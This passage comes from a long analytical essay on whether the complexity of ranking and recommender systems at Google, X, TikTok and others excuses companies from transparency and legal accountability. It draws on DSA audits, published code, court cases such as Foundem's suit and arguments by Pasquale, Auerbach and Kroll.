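Real users can supply that history by donating their feeds through a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used to reorder posts on X. But people who volunteer may not be typical, and a donated feed contains only the posts the system showed. X's software gathers about 1,700 candidates each time it assembles a feed. If the user scrolls through 50, the researcher never sees the other 1,650. A feed with 30 right-wing posts and 20 left-wing ones might reflect a biased ranking, or right-wing accounts might have posted more that day.

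The company has the missing data. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by the authorities can get non-public data from very large platforms and search engines if they need it to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or children. The law also gives researchers access to public data and lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender system works. These duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

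A right to data doesn't guarantee usable data. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have made it burdensome for researchers to request public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access. Gaps in the data can be worse than a small sample. For example, if a platform's research tool leaves out posts that the platform later deleted, a researcher will underestimate how far rule-breaking posts spread, and collecting more data with the same tool won't correct the error.

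### What paid auditors write

Internal records can be more informative than anything outsiders collect, because companies run experiments on their own users and keep the results. Most of the evidence about Facebook's point system and much of the evidence about Google's signals came from such records, which became public only through a leak and a lawsuit.

The Digital Services Act is meant to make this kind of inspection routine. Every year, each very large platform must assess the risks it creates, including those from the design of its recommender system, and pay an independent auditor to check its compliance. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all nineteen audit reports from the first round, published in 2024. The auditors mostly checked paperwork, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and connected each risk to a countermeasure.

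Google Search's auditor, EY, recommended a clearer policy for deciding when a new feature needs a risk assessment before launch, but didn't name a feature that should have had one. Google launches thousands of changes to search a year, and EY's advice leaves Google to decide which are important enough to assess.

X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was much tougher. It found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommender system affected the risks listed in the law. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had counted this only as a way of reducing risk, but FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up also added to the risk. X told FTI that it had assessed the risks of its data use separately, but never produced the assessment.

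X declined to follow the recommendations on risk and hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on any duty the Commission was investigating at X. In the first round, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress had also declined to give an opinion on how the companies managed systemic risks. They explained that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

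These refusals are poor evidence that ranking systems are too complex to audit. The auditors gave a legal reason for them, and FTI had reached conclusions about X despite an open investigation.

The refusals also make the overall results hard to interpret. KPMG (2026), which itself audits platforms under the Act, counted 79% positive opinions, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative in the second round, compared with 72%, 17% and 11% in the first. The three shares add up to 100% in both rounds, so they seem to leave out every duty on which an auditor gave no opinion. The change from "negative" to no conclusion by X's auditor would therefore have improved the figures even if X had changed nothing.

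The third round is now coming out, though platforms had not published all the reports by 1 December. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that child safety dominates this round. FTI rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after rejecting the site's reasons for not checking every visitor's age. The verdict was clear, but an auditor can reach it without studying a ranking system.

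### What X published

Twitter, now X, published much of the code behind its feed in March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer tested how far this is possible with the September 2025 version of the code, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code to its source. At 13 points they could go no further because X had withheld something the decision depended on, such as a trained model, a list or a setting.

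The most important omissions concern the score. X's models predict how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it and so on, and the system adds up the predictions:

$$\text{score} = w_1P(\text{like}) + w_2P(\text{reply}) + \dots$$

In the public code, all 30 weights are zero, so every post would get the same score. The live system loads its real weights from somewhere else. An example with invented probabilities shows how much they matter:

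| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.1% | 0.101 | 0.127 |
| Post B | 4% | 0.4% | 0.044 | 0.148 |

If a like counts as 1, post A ranks higher when a reply also counts as 1, and post B ranks higher when a reply counts as 27, the ratio in a file that accompanied the 2023 release. Someone who knew the current weights would still need the model that predicts the probabilities, and X didn't publish that either.

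Reading the code was still useful, particularly for rules that engineers had written by hand. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which people could buy, by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 version, these multipliers are gone or are in code that no longer runs. The checkmark is now one input to a learned model, so a reader can see that the ranking uses it but not whether it helps.

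Bekavac and Mayer also found that the code can have Grok, X's language model, label each post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts this. But if X turns on a setting, the software also logs how many posts of each kind it has shown to each user. X doesn't tell users about this, and no study of feeds would have uncovered it.

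Published code can mislead, too. X left old software in the release, including 36 references to settings that no longer exist. An auditor who didn't check which parts the current feed uses could easily accuse X of using a boost it had already dropped. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

In January 2026 X published the code for a new system. PPC Land reported that Musk had promised to release all the code that decides which posts and advertisements users see, and to update it every month. X (2026) says in the documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A model based on Grok uses a user's past likes, replies and shares to predict what the user will do with each new post. This is nearly the opposite of Google's policy of feeding its models' scores into a formula that engineers understand.

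Some hand-written rules remain. The software removes duplicates, old posts and posts by people the user has blocked, and lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. Engineers also still decide how much each prediction counts. The documentation gives the formula, in which likes count for a post and blocks count against it, but doesn't give the weights. In May, X added a small trained model that anyone can run.

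When the new system appeared, users complained that their posts were reaching fewer people or that it was censoring them. According to LexisNexis, Musk replied, "We know the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements," and argued that at least people could watch X improve it. Users could see changes to the code, but they couldn't use the code to check whether their complaints were justified, because doing so required weights and a full-sized model they didn't have.

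### Two billion lines

In 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or see it banned. The US government feared that China could secretly influence what Americans saw. TikTok had proposed instead that the American technology company Oracle inspect its source code.

The government called this impractical. An official wrote that the code had 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows, and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years even if nobody changed the code (Complete Music Update, 2024). A government lawyer told the court that the code changed 1,000 times a day, according to PhoneArena's *It could take up to three years to review TikTok's source code*.

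A witness for TikTok, who had set up code reviews for the US government, answered that the 2 billion lines covered the whole platform, including its servers. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines. Reviewers also read only selected parts themselves. They use programs to scan for problems and compare borrowed code with the public original. After the first review they can concentrate on changes, and they can run the finished software in isolation to see what it does. TikTok's proposal gave Oracle 180 days for the first review, or about 11 million lines a day, so software would have had to do nearly all of the reviewing.

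The size of the code has since become a weaker objection. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to trace connections through X's code, then checked the results themselves. Two billion lines is more than 3,000 times as much code, but AI models can divide up the reading in a way a small team of people can't.

Two of the government's other arguments don't depend on the size of the code. TikTok had a feature called "heating", which let employees boost a video by hand. The Department of Justice (2024) argued that a reviewer could verify every line of code and still not know whether employees would use the feature for ordinary marketing or for Chinese propaganda. It also argued that nobody could tell in real time, from the videos alone, whether a video had become popular on its own or had been boosted.

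Both points seem right, but they are reasons to inspect records as well as code. TikTok's witness explained that every heating campaign had an identification number, and that under the proposal a separate American unit would have to approve each campaign and Oracle would check the records against written policies. The government didn't trust that unit to resist pressure from ByteDance. That objection is about the people involved, and it would apply however simple the software was.

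The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court that heard the case, upheld the law. It called the dispute over whether Oracle's review would be sufficient "a matter of judgment, not of fact" and deferred to the government's judgement on national security. It did not find that the code was impossible to review.

Code review then became one of the safeguards when ByteDance sold the American business in January 2026. In a letter to the new company that May, Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) repeated the figure of 2 billion lines and added that a thorough review would delay updates. He also asked how reviewers would distinguish malicious code from ordinary commercial ranking. A rule that favours videos people watch to the end, for example, could serve either purpose. The company also promised to retrain the recommendation algorithm, which makes sense because the way a learned system ranks videos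 depends on its weights. Markey complained that the company hadn't said which parts it would retrain or on what data.

### Testing the model, judging the results

Someone with access to a trained model can learn a lot without interpreting its weights. Bekavac and Mayer suggest giving X's model the same post twice, once with a checkmark and once without, and comparing the scores. If the checkmark raised the score by 20% on average across 10,000 posts, buying one would help, even if nobody could explain how the model came to score those posts higher. The new model suits such tests because each post's score doesn't depend on the other candidates.

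An auditor would have to test the real model, because the small one that X released may have learned to treat checkmarks differently. The auditor would also need the live weights and filters, and would have to repeat the test whenever X retrained the model. Grok may label the same post differently the second time, so the auditor would also need the labels that X stored when it ranked the post. An auditor can't learn how people react to the feed by testing the model alone.

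The law professor Anupam Chander made a broader case for looking at results in *The Racist Algorithm?* (2017), an essay on the Pasquale book that Auerbach had reviewed. Chander thought that human minds are at least as opaque as the algorithms that replace them. He also thought programmers would rarely write a discriminatory rule on purpose, and expected discrimination to come mainly from data about a world that already discriminates. The code would then look neutral, so he wanted people to examine a system's inputs and outputs and correct the system if some groups do worse.

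Suppose a recruitment site ranks applicants by how likely employers are to click on them, and its code doesn't mention sex. If employers have clicked less often on women than on equally qualified men, the model may still learn to rank women lower, perhaps based on their hobbies or the colleges they attended. Comparing the average positions of equally qualified men and women would reveal this, but reading the code would not.

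Chander's argument is convincing for discrimination, and the Google Shopping case suggests that it also applies when a company favours its own products. In practice, though, the auditor must decide which groups to compare and what "equally qualified" means, and the company may not have recorded people's sex or race. Results can also fail to show the cause, as they did for Twitter. Some of what outsiders want to know doesn't appear in the results, such as X's ability to log the political leaning of what each user sees. Source code is a better way to find such things, even when the ranking is entirely learned.

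Internal experiments can identify the missing cause. When Facebook tested a weaker boost for reshared posts, for example, it learned what the boost had been doing and what changing it would achieve. Outsiders could not have run that test or worked out its result by reading the code. Vetted researchers can now probably request such results under Article 40, if they know or can guess that the company ran the experiment.

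## Is complexity used as an excuse?

A company that refuses a request for such results may say that it won't share them or that it can't explain them. A court can respond to the first answer by ordering disclosure, but no order can make a company hand over an explanation it doesn't have. Companies therefore have a reason to plead complexity even when the real obstacle is secrecy, and Frank Pasquale, whose book Auerbach had reviewed, thinks people should be suspicious of that claim.

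### Pasquale's case

Pasquale's book and his 2016 reply to Auerbach together make an argument with four premises:

1. At technology companies, secrecy does more than complexity to stop people from understanding how systems work.
2. People can remedy this, because companies and laws create the secrecy.
3. Defenders of the companies nevertheless appeal to complexity, and combine it with trade secrecy and free speech to keep the law away from every stage of the process.
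4. Even if nobody can understand a system, regulators can control what goes into it, where companies use it and what comes out.

He concludes that complexity is not a good reason to leave such systems unregulated.

In the book's introduction, Pasquale writes that for technology companies "complexity is not as important as secrecy", because Google's engineers work on a "closed system", the company's own copy of the web. That system is not fully closed, since site owners keep rewriting their pages in response to the ranking. Pasquale also partly agrees with Auerbach, because he names the scale of these companies' methods as a cause alongside secrecy.

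Still, the first premise fits the search engine he was writing about. The book came out before Google introduced RankBrain, when Google's engineers were deliberately keeping their formulas understandable. Outsiders who couldn't tell how Google ranked pages mostly lacked information that somebody at Google had.

The second premise is weaker. Pasquale defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", which fits a secret formula well, because the company can publish it. But the definition leaves out incomprehensibility that has no remedy, so it can't be used to show that all incomprehensibility has one. Google could not have published a readable account of everything DeepRank had learned, because its engineers didn't have one.

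The third premise comes from the 2016 reply. Pasquale calls the appeal to infinitely complex algorithms the "sweet mystery of machine learning". The phrase echoes Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court, who mocked a colleague's words about the mystery of human life as a "sweet-mystery-of-life passage" and warned that such language could destroy the rule of law. Pasquale describes a separate defence for each stage: the data going in are trade secrets, the processing is too complex for any human to understand, and the results are free expression. A court that accepted all three would have nothing left to examine.

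He attributes the full set of defences to "the most laissez-faire commentators". His examples of people who cite complexity as a defence are the technology press, Auerbach and the head of a lending company. He doesn't quote Google or Facebook doing this, so the premise needs to be checked against what those companies have said.

The fourth premise would be enough for his conclusion even if the others failed. A regulator can ban health data from credit scores and check which data sets a lender uses without following the calculation. It can also deny privileges to banks that can't explain their loan decisions, or forbid results that put certain groups at a disadvantage. When someone asked the chief executive of the lending company Affirm why it had made a particular loan, he answered, "I wouldn't know." Its lawyer added that Affirm wanted to avoid a tool that seemed neutral but whose impact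 was not. So the company thought it could watch for unfair results without knowing the reason for each loan.

Pasquale had been less firm about this in the book. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, had claimed that nobody can get more than a glimpse of how modern financial systems work. Pasquale seemed to grant that if this were true, "libertarian policy would seem to be the only reasonable response". The 2016 position is better because it doesn't depend on whether engineers understand their systems.

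### Two searches, twelve years apart

In the spring of 2004, Google's first result for the query "Jew" was Jew Watch, an antisemitic site. After people complained and signed a petition, Google wrote in a published explanation that its algorithms used thousands of factors, and that subtleties of language sometimes caused anomalies that nobody could predict. It added that its employees' beliefs didn't affect the results, and that it didn't remove pages just because people complained.

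In the same explanation, Google wrote that the word "Jew" on its own often appears in antisemitic writing, while people writing about the religion are more likely to use words such as "Judaism". So Google may well have been unable to predict this result, but it could explain it fairly clearly. Bloggers outside Google even changed the result. They knew that Google counted links, so they linked the word "Jew" to Wikipedia's article on the subject, and the article rose to the top for a time.

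Google could have moved the site down by hand, but it had a serious reason not to. Every group that disliked a result would then have asked for the same treatment. Leaving the site where it was was a policy decision, and the remark about unpredictable anomalies made it look more like a technical limit.

In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported in the Observer that the first result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page from Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, listing reasons to believe it hadn't. Google at first replied, much as in 2004, that showing hate sites did not mean endorsing them. Later that month it said it had changed its algorithm to bring up more credible pages. In April 2017 Ben Gomes, a Google vice-president, wrote that about 0.25% of daily queries had been returning offensive or clearly misleading content. Google was handling at least 2 trillion searches a year,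 so this meant about 14 million a day. Gomes announced new guidelines for the human raters and further changes to the ranking signals.

Google's system was harder to understand in 2016 than in 2004, since RankBrain had been running for more than a year, yet Google acted within weeks. Complexity therefore can't explain why it corrected the 2016 result but left the 2004 one to the algorithm. Better tools, such as more developed measures of page quality, may explain some of the difference, but the company had also become more willing to treat a hateful top result as a fault.

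Google has also used the free-speech defence. Search King, an Oklahoma company, sued it for deliberately lowering the company's PageRank. Google won in 2003 by arguing that PageRank scores were opinions protected by the US Constitution. A year later, it assured people upset by Jew Watch that its employees' opinions played no part in its rankings. The two statements are compatible, because a formula can reflect a company's opinion of what is relevant without reflecting anyone's opinion of Jews. But a company that claims its rankings as its own speech can't easily deny responsibility for them when the results are bad.

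### "Need-to-know"

The slides for *Ranking for Research*, an internal Google talk, show how carefully the company guarded what its engineers knew. The talk was for researchers whose help the search team wanted, and only those actively working to improve search could open the slides. Google told them to discuss how search works only with people who needed to know, because search marketers, competitors and "patent trolls" (firms that make money by suing over patents) would use any leak against the company. The slides also give as reasons that Google was often sued, that its emails about search were likely to end up in lawsuits, and that employees had repeatedly leaked internal messages to the press.

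Researchers were told to discuss "social fairness" in search results with great caution and to consider how an email would read to "reporters, regulators, and litigants". They were told not to discuss political bias in writing at all. On the use of clicks in ranking, the slide reads: "Google has a public position. It is debatable. But please don't craft your own." Years later, Nayak explained in court how Navboost uses clicks.

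These slides strongly support Pasquale's first premise. The concern in them is that outsiders would understand search, or would misunderstand a careless email about it, not that search is too complex to discuss. A company facing constant lawsuits would probably warn its staff about emails even if it had nothing to hide, so the advice doesn't prove wrongdoing. The slides also describe political bias as an important topic that Google takes seriously.

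But secrecy of this kind can create real ignorance inside the company. Suppose an engineer notices that a signal lowers the ranking of small newspapers, most of which support one party. If she mentions it to a colleague but writes nothing down, the next person to work on the signal won't know. When a regulator asks whether anybody studied the effect, Google may truthfully answer that it has no record. That would sound like evidence of complexity, but the record would be missing because of a rule about emails.

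### Foundem's expert

The best test of Pasquale's argument in court is a British lawsuit. Adam and Shivaun Raff launched Foundem, a price-comparison site, in 2006. That summer Google began applying a ranking adjustment to it that the court papers call Algorithm A. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Order* (2026) includes a list of issues, agreed by both sides, which notes that Google "whitelisted" Foundem in December 2009, exempting it from Algorithm A. Google could evidently switch off this adjustment for a single site, however complicated the rest of the system was. In April 2011 Panda, a later adjustment aimed at low-quality sites, pushed Foundem down again.

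Foundem sued Google in 2012. Some of its claims relied on the European Commission's investigation of Google's shopping service, and others went further, alleging for example that Google had penalised Foundem without good reason. In 2019 Google asked the High Court to throw out the claims that went further. It supported this with statements from two of its engineers, Cody Kwok and Michael Pohl, about what the algorithms were for and how they worked.

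According to the judge's ruling, Roth's *Approved Judgment* (2020), Google had put some of the documents behind this evidence into an inner "confidentiality ring", so only ten named lawyers on Foundem's side could read them. Google didn't dispute that the lawyers needed an expert to understand such technical documents properly. Foundem therefore asked the court to admit Philipp Klöckner to the ring. He was a consultant in Berlin who advised companies on how to rank higher in search engines. Foundem's solicitors said that every other candidate they had approached, including academics, had refused to testify against Google.

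Google objected to Klöckner because he advised websites for a living. It was concerned that someone in that job could hardly avoid using what he had learned, even unconsciously, and that his clients would then have an advantage over other sites. It didn't accuse him of planning to break his promise of confidentiality. Klöckner replied that without the documents he couldn't check what Kwok had said. He couldn't tell, for example, whether the signals behind Algorithm A picked out sites with little content of their own while sparing genuine competitors.

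Google also argued that the secret documents were included mainly to show what the Commission had already seen. Roth read Kwok's statement and disagreed, finding that Kwok was explaining how the ranking algorithms worked and how Google had applied them to comparison sites generally and to Foundem in particular. He accepted that Google had a legitimate interest in keeping the material from search marketers, but thought Foundem's right to a fair hearing mattered more. He therefore let Google choose between showing Klöckner the documents and no longer relying on the parts of its engineers' evidence that Klöckner needed them to check. Google had until 7 April 2020 to choose, according to *A welcome step forward for claimants fighting the confidentiality claims* (2020), an article by Hausfeld, the law firm representing Foundem.

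The Raffs eventually entered the inner ring themselves. According to Roth's *Judgment (Admissibility Application)* (2026), they promised in exchange not to work in the field again until five years after the case ended. Google then objected that Adam Raff's trial statement contained expert opinion although he wasn't an independent expert. Roth allowed most of the opinions because Raff had about 33 years of experience with software, Google could cross-examine him, and Google had already submitted a reply from Matt Cutts, who had worked on its search quality team for many years. Roth also mentioned a "massive inequality of arms" between the two sides.

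In May 2026 the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which had taken over the case, appointed its own data-science expert, Iadh Ounis. The trial opened on 22 June, with two former Google engineers due to give evidence by video. The parties reached a confidential settlement during the trial, according to the tribunal's history of the case. The tribunal's *Consent Order (Withdrawal)* (2026) ended the case on 27 July. So the tribunal never decided whether Google had been justified in demoting Foundem, and the public still can't read the engineers' full explanation.

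In the arguments that Roth recorded in 2020, Google did not claim that its ranking was too complex to explain. Its engineers explained it, down to the treatment of one small website, when the explanation might get claims dismissed. Google then resisted letting an expert for the other side check that explanation. Secrecy made the documents incomprehensible to Foundem's lawyers, and an expert could have remedied that. This is as close to Pasquale's definition of opacity as a real case is likely to come. However, the case concerns adjustments from before RankBrain, so it isn't evidence that Google's engineers could explain a learned model's decision equally well.

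Google also argued that there was no "objective benchmark of relevance" by which Foundem deserved any particular position. This was a better argument than complexity would have been, and it is largely true. But a court doesn't need to know the ideal ranking to examine whether Google treated similar sites differently.

English courts haven't always sided with the people asking for access. Kelkoo, another comparison site suing Google, asked for more people to be allowed to read Google's confidential documents, and in 2021 Judge Alan Johns refused. *Google's search-secrets defeat of Kelkoo offers litigation confidentiality lessons* (Zekaria, 2021) reports that Johns thought a procedural mistake might expose valuable secrets in documents that turned out to be irrelevant. The case was at an early stage, and he thought Kelkoo could still take part properly. Kelkoo's claim has outlasted Foundem's,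 and Law360's *Kelkoo Says Google's EU Fine Supports UK Damages Claim* reports that Kelkoo has since cited a €460 million fine against Google under the EU's digital markets rules.

### Easy to copy, hard to understand

Google has told American courts that competitors could work out how parts of its ranking operate if they had its data, which seems to contradict any claim that the ranking is inscrutable. Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim made this point repeatedly in the interview notes released by the U.S. Department of Justice, and described most signals as hand-crafted. He said page quality would be easy to reverse engineer because a site's score hardly changes from one query to the next. Competitors could also use the logs to determine when Google shows its suicide-prevention box, without repeating the work that went into it. A leak of Google documents had revealed the names of some ranking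 components but not their curves and thresholds, which Kim thought competitors could probably get from the data.

For a hand-crafted signal this is quite believable. Take the earlier example of a curve that turns the number of links $x$ into a score $s$, with midpoint $m$ and steepness $k$. Its formula can be rearranged as

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = k(x-m)$$

Suppose a competitor learns that a page with 6 links scores 0.12 and a page with 14 links scores 0.88. The left side is about −2 for the first page and +2 for the second. It rises by 4 over 8 extra links, so $k$ is 0.5, and it reaches zero halfway between the two, at 10 links, so $m$ is 10. With two scores, the competitor has recovered both numbers that Google's engineers chose, and knows what each one means. Real data would be messier, and the competitor might see only the order of the results instead of the scores, but would also have millions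 of examples.

A competitor could also copy a neural network without understanding it, by collecting its scores for millions of queries and pages and training another network to reproduce them. Nobody would understand the second network either, and the two might even rely on different cues, like D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers.

Kim said that the right settings were difficult to find but would be easy to copy, which is true of many trade secrets. He may have exaggerated how easy copying would be, since the call was part of Google's legal defence. His argument is evidence that the hand-crafted signals aren't inscrutable, though he never said they were, and it doesn't refute the claim that learned models are inscrutable.

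If a competitor could use Google's logs to find out when the suicide-prevention box appears, an auditor could too, and could also look for people who should have seen the box and didn't. Google would therefore contradict itself if it told a judge that its data would reveal its methods but told a regulator that outsiders could learn nothing useful from the data.

### When the excuse is true

Auerbach answered suspicions like Pasquale's by arguing that companies would rather look evil than out of control. An evil company at least seems competent, but advertisers and investors may leave a company that doesn't know what its own product is doing. If he is right, an admission of ignorance deserves some trust because it is embarrassing. Paul Haahr's half-joke about RankBrain, for example, brought Google an unflattering headline and no obvious benefit.

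But what embarrasses a company depends on its audience. "We can't control it" would alarm an advertiser, but it may be the company's best defence before a judge deciding whether the company set out to ruin a competitor. Auerbach's point is therefore convincing for remarks at conferences and in internal memos, and much less so for statements made to avoid a penalty.

Fighting spam is also a real reason for secrecy. In January 2026, Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, asked a court to suspend an order to share data with competitors, including a spam score for every page in Google's index. In a statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026), she explained that spammers often buy or hack respectable websites and fill them with junk. With a leaked list of scores, they could choose the sites that Google trusts most, so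 "fighting spam depends on obscurity." Pasquale accepts that some secrecy is justified, such as hiding from terrorists what security agents are looking for.

This is a good argument for keeping the scores from spammers, but a weaker one for keeping them from a judge or from an expert who has promised a court not to reveal them. Some secrets also lose their value with time. Roth mentioned a presumption in EU law that documents at least five years old are no longer confidential, although he accepted that Google's older material was still sensitive. He complained that companies in competition cases increasingly claimed too much confidentiality and then withdrew the claims when somebody objected, but he declined to say whether Google had done so.

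A company can use complexity as an excuse even when the complexity is real. Google's engineers can't turn everything DeepRank has learned into readable rules, and this limit may sometimes help Google in legal disputes. Pasquale can fairly object when a company goes from "we can't explain this score" to "nobody may question it". The computer scientist Joshua Kroll has likewise argued that calling a system inscrutable makes it too easy for its owner to avoid responsibility.

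### Gaslighting and enchantment

Companies sometimes use the opposite tactic and insist that only they understand the algorithm. The communication researcher Kelley Cotter called this "black box gaslighting" in a study of Instagram. She interviewed 17 influencers and read what others had posted. Many of them believed in shadowbanning, in which a platform hides a person's posts from other users without telling them. They had seen their audiences suddenly shrink or their posts stop appearing under the hashtags they used. Instagram denied that shadowbanning existed. Cotter argued that platforms can use their reputation for knowing the algorithm to make users doubt what they have seen, and so weaken criticism that may be justified.

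Seventeen interviews can't show how often the influencers were right. A post may lose its audience because people found it dull, and few creators will think of that explanation first. But the influencers had some grounds for suspicion. In April 2019 Instagram announced that it would stop recommending some posts that it considered inappropriate but that broke none of its rules. An account's followers could still see such a post, but it might not appear on hashtag pages. Whether that counts as shadowbanning depends mostly on the definition. In December 2022 Instagram began letting professional accounts check whether it was withholding their posts from recommendations. To do this, it only had to show people a decision it had already recorded, not explain the whole ranking.

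In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford wrote that people present deep learning both as magical, with results nobody can explain, and as deterministic, able to reliably detect and predict facts about the world. Campolo and Crawford argued that this combination gives the systems authority while protecting their makers from responsibility. People hesitate to reject a result from a model that is supposed to be more accurate than any human, and they can't easily argue with a result nobody can explain.

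One of their examples is a 2017 study in which a program guessed from photographs on a dating site whether people were gay. The program's developers reported that it distinguished gay from straight men 81% of the time, and suggested that it had detected the effects of hormones on the shape of the face. Other researchers pointed to more ordinary differences between the groups' photographs, such as glasses, make-up and the angle of the camera. They raised this possibility by surveying people about their appearance and habits and looking at the pictures, without having to decode the network's weights.

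Campolo and Crawford studied how people talk about AI, so their article isn't evidence that any particular company has escaped a penalty this way. But the face study illustrates why people should be more careful about trusting a model when they can't explain its result.

### Telling an excuse from a fact

When told that a system is too complex to understand, an outsider can check whether the company explains it when doing so helps the company. Google's engineers could describe how its algorithms had treated Foundem when Google wanted Foundem's claims dismissed. In the dispute over TikTok's code, each side's view of complexity was tied to what it wanted from the court. The US government argued that the code was too complex to review, while TikTok, which faced a ban, insisted that reviewers could manage.

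It also helps if the claim is specific. When Nayak admitted that he couldn't clearly state what DeepRank had learned, he made a claim that others could test by examining the model. The statement "Our algorithms use thousands of factors" doesn't identify anything to examine, and it would be just as true of a system whose engineers could explain every result.

The claim that a system is too complex should also answer the question people asked. A lender may have no short explanation for why one loan applicant failed, but the complexity of its model is seldom a reason to refuse to say how many women failed, which data it used or whether it can reverse the decision. Companies often use their answer to the first kind of question to respond to the others. In 2004, when people asked Google to move a page, it replied that it couldn't have predicted where the page would appear.

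What a company does about its ignorance is probably the best evidence of whether it is using complexity as an excuse, because actions are harder to fake than statements. Google tried to break DeepRank's output into parts that its engineers could recognise, as one would expect from people who found the opacity a nuisance. But its instruction not to discuss political bias in writing made a possible problem harder for its own staff to study.

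## Can a company be held responsible for a system it cannot explain?

A company can be responsible for its model's decision even if its engineers have tried and failed to find out why the model turned down a loan applicant or moved a website to page four. Responsibility doesn't always depend on being able to explain what happened. Dog owners, for example, pay for bites even when they can't explain why the dog bit.

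### Kroll's four premises

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, rejected an earlier step too, the idea that some systems are beyond understanding at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People build or run every software system for some purpose, and they make choices and assumptions along the way.
2. An investigator can understand a system through its design, meaning its goals, the alternatives its developers rejected and the tests they ran.
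3. An investigator can also understand it through its outcomes, by measuring what goes in, what comes out and what then happens to people.
4. Somebody decided that the system was fit for its use, and had reasons for thinking so.

Kroll concludes that no system is wholly inscrutable. When outsiders can't understand a system, he blames the power of the people who control it. He thinks the law should require companies to record and disclose their assumptions, their choices and their reasons for thinking a system adequate, rather than explain each output.

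Kroll mostly uses "understand" to mean understanding a system's design and behaviour. He accepts that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand, so he and Auerbach disagree less than the title suggests. He thinks people who ask for the mechanism are often asking for the wrong thing.

His best example is COMPAS, the tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica compared its ratings with later arrests and found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Researchers then showed that such a gap follows from the arithmetic. Here are two invented groups:

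| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high risk and arrested again | 300 | 120 |
| Rated high risk but not arrested again | 200 | 80 |

A high-risk rating means the same in both groups, because 60% of the people who get one are arrested again. But among people who are not arrested again, the tool rates 200 of 500 in group A (40%) and 80 of 800 in group B (10%) as high-risk. Reading the model's internal steps wouldn't remove the conflict between these two kinds of equality. Somebody has to choose which matters more, and a court can ask who made that choice and why.

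The first premise is weaker than it looks, because engineers use systems for purposes their builders never considered, as when one team takes another team's spam scores from a log. But the engineer who reused the scores also had a purpose, and could be asked about it.

### Launching without good evidence

The fourth premise is the easiest to challenge, because a manager can decide that a system is fit for use without adequate evidence that it is. Say a lender tests a new model on 10,000 past loans and finds that it predicts defaults well. All of those loans went to people the old model had accepted, so the test includes no data on the people the old model rejected. The manager approves the launch in good faith. An investigator who asks for the reasons will learn what the manager believed, but not whether the model treats applicants correctly.

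Kroll anticipated part of this problem. He writes that people too often build systems by applying machine learning to data without asking what the results should capture, and he calls the resulting inscrutability a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness". He also calls using inadequate technology "malpractice" by whoever controls the system. So he would probably answer that if the lender can't produce any evidence about rejected applicants, the investigator can conclude, without looking inside the model, that the lender was careless.

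That seems right about responsibility, but it changes Kroll's thesis. Kroll began by arguing that the people in charge always understand their system to some extent, while this answer requires only that they *ought* to understand it well enough before they launch it. Auerbach could accept that and still be right about how companies actually behave.

Malpractice also requires a standard that someone failed to meet. A patient who sues a surgeon can compare the operation with what competent surgeons do. Kroll notes that a mistake is malpractice only if more responsible behaviour could have prevented the harm, and he admits that hardly anyone had worked out what sufficiently responsible behaviour means for software. By this test, the case against Facebook is stronger for 2020, when it had a tested remedy, than for 2018, when it launched its new ranking.

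Two years later, in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll (2020) put more weight on records. An accountable company has to answer to somebody, and it can do so only if it has kept records of how it built and ran the system. He conceded that when developers leave the details of a rule to a learned system, "the rule escapes even the basic level of scrutiny" that engineers and policymakers give to rules they write themselves. The company then has to rely on records of the data and the tests in place of a written rule.

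### Trust without seeing every step

Philosophers of science had already encountered a similar problem in computer simulations. Paul Humphreys called it epistemic opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person if, at a given time, they don't know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque if they could never know all of this, given the kind of creature they are.

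The second definition is easy to satisfy. If a computer performs a billion steps in one second, a person checking one step a second without sleeping would need about 32 years to follow them, even if every line of the program is simple. Opacity in this sense also depends on the observer, so a process that is essentially opaque to a human may not be opaque to another machine.

Much depends on which elements "bear on" the result. The dispute is over whether an engineer needs to know what DeepRank has learned about the world to judge its output. The engineer doesn't need to see each multiplication inside it, just as a shopkeeper doesn't need to watch the transistors in a till.

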